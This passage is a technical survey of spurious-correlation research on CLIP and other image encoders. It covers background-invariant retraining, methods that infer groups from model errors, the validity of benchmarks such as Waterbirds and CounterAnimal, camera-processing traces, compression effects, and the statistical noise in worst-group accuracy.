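Researchers with access to an encoder's weights can make it less sensitive to the background before applying it to the task. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, rely on the observation that CLIP's embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of one vector for the object and one for the background. They pasted objects on backgrounds and compared each composite's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of its parts. With ViT-B/16 encoders, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2.

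Their method, Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP), has two phases. It first pastes a cut-out object on many random backgrounds and averages the embeddings from a frozen copy of the encoder. The object's vector is the same in every composite, while the background vectors average out to something that says nothing about the class. The scaled average a is the object's anchor. The second phase trains the encoder f to give the object this embedding on any background, with the loss

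1 − cos( f(object on a random background), a )

A linear probe on the retrained CLIP encoder reached 92.1% worst-group and 94.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 61.6% and 79.8% on the original encoder. In a version of Waterbirds with no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water in training, methods that look for these rare groups among the training images cannot find any. BAP still reached 91.8% worst-group accuracy on this version, while the original encoder fell to 24.5%.

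As a control, Zaazou and Thomas also trained an ordinary classifier on the same composites, using class labels. It reached 82.7% on the usual Waterbirds and 71.4% on the version without rare groups, so varied backgrounds explain much but not all of the gain. The test is unusually favourable because the composites use the same collections of birds and backgrounds as Waterbirds.

Results on real photographs are therefore more informative. In a test of distinguishing cars from trucks, the training photographs showed every car on grass and every truck on water. BAP raised worst-group accuracy by 30 points over the original CLIP encoder. The composites had included cars but no trucks. On two pairs of similar bird species from CounterAnimal, the gains were above 10 points.

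BAP needs cut-out objects, though not necessarily many or precise ones. Fifty objects on enough backgrounds came within 3% of the result with about 5,000. Replacing exact outlines with bounding boxes lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%. The larger restriction is that the user must know that the background is the problem. BAP can't help with CelebA, where the misleading attribute is part of the person. It also makes the retrained encoder worse at recognising backgrounds.

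### When errors do not reveal the group

PPA, Just Train Twice and rank-constrained adaptation all treat a model's errors as a sign of a neglected group. A model can also misclassify an image for other reasons, such as blur or an unusual pose. On Living-17, which has no spurious attribute, PPA's worst-group accuracy with the ViT-L/14 is 85.0%, compared with 84.0% for an ordinary linear probe. With the ResNet-50, PPA reaches 65.0%. Zhang and Ré got 70.7% from a plain adapter, a result that Zhu and colleagues leave out of their comparison.

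Using a model's errors to find groups can also do serious harm. Gourabathina and colleagues first tested several methods without group labels, choosing settings by worst-class accuracy, and then with full group labels for validation. They used image benchmarks and GRACE, a registry of hospital patients with heart disease, which they grouped by age and sex. The table gives worst-group accuracy first without and then with the validation group labels. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) retrains the last layer with more weight on examples whose true label gets a low probability.

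| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 / 69.1 | 57.6 / 57.6 | 93.3 / 93.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2 / 86.7 | 48.3 / 81.1 | 67.2 / 90.2 |
| AFR | – / 90.4 | – / 82.0 | 52.7 / 87.6 |
| Rank-constrained adaptation | 90.1 / 90.7 | 82.8 / 85.0 | 94.2 / 95.0 |

On GRACE, Just Train Twice and AFR did worse than ERM even with validation labels, and far worse without them. This is probably because a model with 93% accuracy on its worst group makes few systematic errors, so its mistakes are mostly difficult or noisy cases. Rank-constrained adaptation avoided this drop, but without validation labels its lead over ERM is smaller than the variation between training runs.

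The higher figures for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and CelebA come from its original paper and the lower ones from a new run, so implementation differences may explain part of the gap. Even so, much of the method's apparent success without group labels seems to depend on the labels used for validation.

Wrong class labels cause a more specific problem. Suppose that 1% of the Waterbirds training images had the wrong label. About 35 of the 3,498 landbirds on land would then be labelled "waterbird", alongside about 55 real waterbirds on land. A classifier that relies on backgrounds would predict "landbird" for both kinds, so both would count as errors, and nearly 40% of the apparent rare group would be landbirds. Giving the mislabelled images more weight would teach the classifier the wrong answer. True background labels wouldn't help, since both kinds of bird are on land.

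Zhu and colleagues tested PPA with errors in the inferred groups, and worst-group accuracy stayed high as long as fewer than 10% of the group labels were random. But they changed group labels only within each class and kept the class labels correct, so the test doesn't cover mislabelled images. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that noisy labels and badly calibrated probabilities can mislead their method.

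Using text to find the group has its own limitations. Orth-Cali and TIE* need someone to name the attribute. PPA needs only class names, but the text encoder must represent their meaning well. Zhu and colleagues note that CLIP may have no useful class embedding to remove for an illness visible in X-rays, for example.

Knowing one attribute only partly protects against others. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any set of groups contains at least one whose omission means that either the ERM model is already optimal for the remaining groups, or some optimal solution for them does worse than ERM on the omitted group. The proof doesn't establish how often the second case occurs.

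In their experiments, partial knowledge usually still helped. They gave the methods labels for one identity in CivilComments and measured accuracy on the worst group across all identities. ERM reached 48.0%. Group DRO reached 66.7% when the known identity was Black, 62.9% when it was LGBTQ and 63.3% when it was Muslim. Rank-constrained adaptation reached 66.1%, 66.8% and 65.2% in the same three cases.

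## What group benchmarks can and cannot show

Much of the reputation of contrastive adapters, Project-Probe-Aggregate and competing methods comes from their results on Waterbirds and CelebA. Someone with a different dataset needs to know whether a method that does well on these two will do well on theirs.

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods from SubpopBench, a library that runs many methods on the same datasets. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects, plants and animals in six contexts such as grass or dim light. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the best method on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++.

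Chance may play a large part in the disagreement between rankings on Waterbirds and NICO++. Rankings can disagree by chance when all methods score nearly the same on one benchmark. Bell and colleagues rule this out because the scores had similar standard deviations on both, 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++. But in their own runs, three methods scored 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78% on NICO++. These scores equal 15/45, 16/45 and 17/45, which is consistent with averaging three runs on a group of only 15 test images. In a group that small, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 12 points. Methods tested on the same images share some of that error, but a spread of 5.8 points could still be mostly noise.

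The best method can also change on a single benchmark. In the team's own runs on Waterbirds, LISA rather than DFR performed best. LISA trains on blends of two images.

### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements that a benchmark for spurious correlations should meet.

- **ERM failure.** A model trained by ERM must do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
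- **Discriminative power.** Different methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark must rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

One proposed requirement for a group benchmark is that an ERM model's accuracy varies across groups, as measured by the standard deviation. This is 12.7 points on Waterbirds, 23.6 on CelebA and 0.7 on ImageNetBG, a nine-class set intended to test reliance on backgrounds. ImageNetBG fails the requirement, but this may reflect missing labels more than the images, because SubpopBench has no background labels for it and uses the classes as groups.

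The measure for the second requirement is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. ImageNetBG fails again at 2.2 points, while MetaShift passes at 3.0, so the cutoff is a matter of judgement.

### Measuring how much the shortcut matters

The third requirement needs a measure of how similar two benchmarks are. Bell and colleagues compare them by how much the spurious correlation adds to the difficulty of the task. They train one model by ERM and another with each image weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. The statistic K compares how well the two models predict the labels of the worst test group:

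K = log [ P(Y_wg | X_wg, M_RW) / P(Y_wg | X_wg, M_ERM) ]

X_wg and Y_wg are the images and labels of that group, M_RW is the reweighted model, and M_ERM is the ordinary model. A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot.

K is 1.32 for Waterbirds, 2.39 for CelebA and −0.47 for NICO++. Values this small suggest the team averages the logarithm over images. If so, the reweighted model typically gives the correct label about 3.7 times as much probability as the ERM model on Waterbirds, and 11 times as much on CelebA. On NICO++ it gives the correct label less probability than the ERM model does, so a method designed to remove shortcuts has little to fix there.

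Counting how often the attribute and the label occur together would be simpler than computing K, but a strong correlation is harmless if the model can't detect the attribute. K fell when Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds and rose when they added noise to the birds. Computing K with a model trained by group DRO instead of the reweighted model gave almost the same values (a correlation of 0.97).

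Bell and colleagues then checked whether benchmarks with similar K rank methods similarly. The relation was strongest for Waterbirds and Citybirds, weaker for CelebA and absent for MultiNLI. The result for the first two is partly due to their shared origin, since the team made Citybirds by replacing the land and water scenes in Waterbirds with rural and urban ones. CelebA meets all three requirements, but they still think nobody should use it for benchmarking, because its binary gender labels can reinforce harmful views.

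### Does the most similar benchmark pick the best method?

Bell and colleagues advise calculating K for your dataset, then using the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new problem. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. ReSample, which draws images from rare groups more often, had the best average over the valid benchmarks, and group DRO had the best average over all the benchmarks.

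| New dataset | Most similar benchmark | Its best method | ReSample | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 87.4 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | 74.0 | 74.2 | 71.8 |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | 88.5 | 88.2 | 89.5 |
| Coloured digits | Waterbirds | 71.1 | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| MetaShift | Coloured digits | 72.3 | 80.0 | 75.9 |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | 35.6 | 35.6 | 33.3 |
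| Waterbirds | Citybirds | 86.7 | 85.6 | 84.8 |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | 59.3 | 58.8 | 58.7 |

Following the advice to match benchmarks by K gives better results than ReSample on five of the eight datasets, but mostly by small margins, and it does 7.7 points worse on MetaShift. It averages 71.8%, compared with 72.3% for ReSample and 71.5% for group DRO. The comparison favors ReSample, because it was selected using an average that includes several of the test datasets. Even so, the evidence for this advice is weak.

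The calculation also requires group labels for the training images and the worst test group. Anyone who has these can compare methods directly on their own data, so K mainly saves computation. K doesn't help users without group labels, and these labels were available to every method in the team's runs.

The published values of K do not apply to CLIP either. Bell and colleagues calculated them with ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a language model, for text, and they warn against comparing values across the two. K would probably vary between CLIP encoders as well. Linear probes do far worse on the worst Waterbirds group with CLIP's ResNet-50 than with its ViT-L/14, so reweighting has much more to correct in the smaller model. The published value of 1.32 may therefore not hold for the encoder used with a given adapter.

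A low K can still be a useful warning. Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from different regions of the world, and ordinary models do worse on some regions. The dataset's K is low, so a shortcut probably isn't the cause, and a method that scores well on Waterbirds may be the wrong fix.

### Why CounterAnimal is hard

Even when one group is clearly harder than another, the attribute that defines the groups may not be the cause. The dispute over CounterAnimal, the set of animal photographs with common and rare backgrounds, is about whether the backgrounds cause the difference in difficulty.

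Wang and colleagues collected 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from the nature site iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They tested one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million LAION pairs, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each one, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the hard group. This left 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

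The accuracy of the model used for the selection drops by 30.2 points between the groups. Accuracy drops by 22 to 24 points for three other CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data, so most of the drop isn't specific to the model used for the selection.

Wang and colleagues also found that ImageNet-trained models lose less accuracy than CLIP models on the hard photographs. An ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 both recognise about 85% of the easy photographs, but the ViT-B/16 recognises 75.0% of the hard ones and the CLIP model 70.3%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of shortcuts specific to CLIP's training data. However, they used a CLIP model to select the hard groups, which gives ImageNet models an advantage. Similarly, the photographs in ImageNet-A were selected using a ResNet-50, and CLIP looks much better on that benchmark.

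Images with different backgrounds also differ in other ways. The selecting model recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees, but a vulture in the sky is usually flying and one in a tree is perched, so the gap may partly reflect the bird's pose.

*Concept Regions Matter* tests the explanation by identifying which parts of the image led to each error. The method groups similar patches of an image, hides one group at a time from CLIP, and records how much the image's similarity to the predicted class falls. An error counts as background-driven if the important patches lie mainly on the background. For errors driven by the object, GPT-4o judges whether the true and predicted classes look alike, as a jaguar and a cheetah do.

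CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Confusions between similar classes made up 60.4% of all errors. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. As a share of all photographs in each group, they rose from about 2.0% to 3.4%, which accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate.

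This estimate may be too low, because the method assigns each error to either the object or the background. A model can rely mainly on the bear in an image while the grass still determines which species it predicts.

Removing the background gives a higher estimate. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, cutting out the animal, enlarging it and placing it on grey reduced the gap for CLIP's ViT-L/14 from 15.0 to 8.5 points. Enlarging the animal also removes differences in size, so the 6.5-point reduction can't be attributed to the background alone. AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the animal's outline but still sees the background, had a gap of 17.0 points without the outline and 15.2 with it. Backgrounds therefore probably explain less than half of CounterAnimal's gap, and perhaps much less.

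### Changing one thing at a time

COVAR, the benchmark introduced in *Concept Regions Matter*, varies the background separately from other factors. It starts with 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes. An image-editing model places each object in 20 backgrounds, which gives 33,000 images. Eleven more versions of each image, with changes that include four sizes, two viewpoints, flips and a rotation, bring the total to 396,000.

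The table shows the accuracy after each kind of change and the share of errors caused by the background, both in percent. The viewpoint and size changes also include the new backgrounds.

| CLIP model and training data | New background | Plus new viewpoint | Plus new size | Background errors, new background | Background errors, plus new size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9 | 21.8 | 22.1 | 14.0 | 38.2 |
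| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 56.5 | 26.7 | 28.3 | 17.1 | 30.1 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7 | 32.2 | 30.1 | 16.9 | 35.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6 | 34.2 | 33.5 | 17.8 | 32.7 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2 | 30.3 | 32.6 | 15.7 | 30.2 |

Changing the viewpoint or size roughly halves accuracy, which supports the criticism of CounterAnimal, since that dataset controls for neither. But new backgrounds alone also lowered the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 by 23.8 points on average, with almost no loss for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Some of this drop may come from the editing model, which can distort the object as well as replace its surroundings.

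Object size and background also interact. Changing the size about doubles the share of background-driven errors, presumably because a small object gives the model little information besides the background. A benchmark that varies only one of the two factors can miss this interaction.

### Groups that nobody listed

Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that somebody defined. In Waterbirds, all waterbirds on land form one group, whatever their species. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell noticeably.

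Some attributes are invisible to the people who define the groups. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) tested 47 image encoders for traces of how a picture was taken and processed. Linear classifiers on the embeddings of CLIP-type models could identify which of six levels of JPEG compression a picture had with over 80% accuracy. Even when 95% of each picture was covered to hide its content, the classifiers for all the CLIP-type models identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

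These traces affect which images lie close together. For a large CLIP model, 70.0% of an image's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, smartphone or other, compared with 54.1% for DINOv2. Clustering CLIP embeddings to find neglected groups could therefore partly sort the images by camera.

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to links between content and camera settings in the training data. In LAION, for example, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. To test whether such links cause the sensitivity, the team assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, then recompressed a chosen share of the images with their class's setting and the rest with a random one. As this share grew, a ResNet-50 trained on the images encoded more information about compression, and also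 about resizing and camera make, which the team had not manipulated.

A repeat of the test used CLIP's training loss on three LAION subsets of 6.4 million images each. The stronger the link between topic and camera settings, the more the camera interfered with finding pictures of the same object.

Removing a model's sensitivity to camera traces can help under ordinary shifts. Adding colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion to a ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. These alterations also discourage reliance on other shortcuts, such as colour, so the camera traces may explain only part of the gain. Stojnić and colleagues leave open how much the traces distort existing benchmarks. Measuring their effect on worst-group accuracy would require test sets with camera labels, which most datasets lack.

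### Compressing a model after testing it

A worst-group score also applies only to the exact model tested. Users often compress a model before deployment, for instance by token pruning, which drops some image patches to save computation. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, measured the effect on a ViT-L/14 that normally processes 256 patches.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, in percent, for two ways of keeping 128 patches. FastV drops patches that receive little attention inside the network. Masking clusters the patches to separate object from background, blacks out the background, and keeps mostly object patches.

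| Dataset | Full model | FastV | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.8 | 59.3 | 67.3 |
| UrbanCars | 22.8 | 26.2 | 40.3 |
| CelebA | 79.6 | 75.6 | 64.7 |
| MetaShift | 86.7 | 87.8 | 52.2 |
| ImageNet-9 | 87.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 |

Masking gained 17 points on Waterbirds and UrbanCars but lost 15 on CelebA, where the misleading attribute is part of the person. A developer who tested it only on Waterbirds would think it made the model more robust. It lowered overall accuracy, averaged over eight datasets, from 79.9% to 48.2%.

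Zawish and Davy propose a way to predict the direction without class labels. For each group g, they compare the average similarity of background and object patches to a general prompt such as "a photo of a bird":

SIM = mean over g of [ s_background(g) − s_object(g) ]

If SIM is positive, the background matches the text better than the object does, and masking should help. The sign was right on seven of eight datasets. One of the seven was a tie, with worst-group accuracy at 0% both with and without masking, and the result is not statistically significant without it.

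The way they identify the object is a more serious problem. Where they expect the background to be misleading, they define the object as the cluster least similar to the prompt. For datasets such as CelebA, they reverse the rule. The first rule makes SIM positive almost automatically, and the second makes it negative. The sign may therefore mostly reflect what the user believed about the dataset. This would also explain why the sign is wrong on MetaShift for all six CLIP models they tested, since they expected masking to help there.

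Using SIM to choose between the two methods gives an average worst-group accuracy of 49.4%, slightly below the 51.1% from always using FastV. Measuring worst-group accuracy again after compression is safer than relying on SIM's prediction.

### The sampling error of the worst group

Group scores often rest on few images. Suppose a model correctly classifies 40 of the 50 test images in its worst group, so the reported accuracy is p = 80%. With n images and z = 1.96, Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

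[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.8 and n = 50, the interval is (0.838 ± 0.117) / 1.077, or 67% to 89%, so the true accuracy could be about 10 points higher or lower than the reported one. The Waterbirds test set has 642 images of waterbirds on land, and the same score on that group would be uncertain by only about 3 points.

Comparing two methods on the same images removes some of this uncertainty, but often not enough. Living-17, for example, has 50 test images per category. Suppose that in one category, the first method gets 8 images right that the second gets wrong, and the second gets 4 right that the first gets wrong. The first leads by 8 percentage points, but if the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 39% of the time. Many published differences on Living-17 are 8 points or smaller.

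Worst-group accuracy is biased downward because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 test images, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 69%. The model would appear to have a robustness gap of 11 points when it has none. The bias grows with the number of groups and shrinks with their size, so it inflates gaps more on benchmarks with many small groups than on Waterbirds. An evaluator can avoid the bias by finding the worst group on validation images and then reporting that group's accuracy on the test images.

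Repeating training with different random seeds doesn't solve either problem, because every run uses the same test images. The variation between runs measures how stable training is, and a method can get the same score every time on an unrepresentative group.

### What validation labels contribute

The same noise affects the choice of configuration. SubpopBench tries 16 random configurations of each method and selects the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images. Waterbirds has 133 validation images of waterbirds on land, so a score of 80% on this group is uncertain by about 7 points. When configurations differ by less than that, the choice between them is partly luck. Test accuracy is still a fair measure of the chosen model, but the selection alone can raise or lower a method's score by several points.

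Validation images are also sometimes better balanced than a user could expect. Retraining only the last layer on held-out images can improve worst-group accuracy, but Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no improvement over ERM when the held-out images had the same group proportions as the training images. Most of the benefit came from better group balance, which automatic feature reweighting achieves indirectly through its weights.

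Waterbirds is the only one of the four benchmarks whose held-out data have a different distribution from the training data. Its validation set is about a quarter the size of its training set but has more than twice as many waterbirds on land. A method that trains on these validation images gets rare examples that someone with a real dataset would first have to find and label. Hill and colleagues avoided this by taking their held-out images from the training set.

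Differences in set-up can affect results more than the choice of method. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training ranged from 20% to 84% across settings on Waterbirds and CelebA. The paper's ResNet-50 results also differed widely from published ones, partly because the experiments retrained only the last layer on features from a deliberately simple training run.
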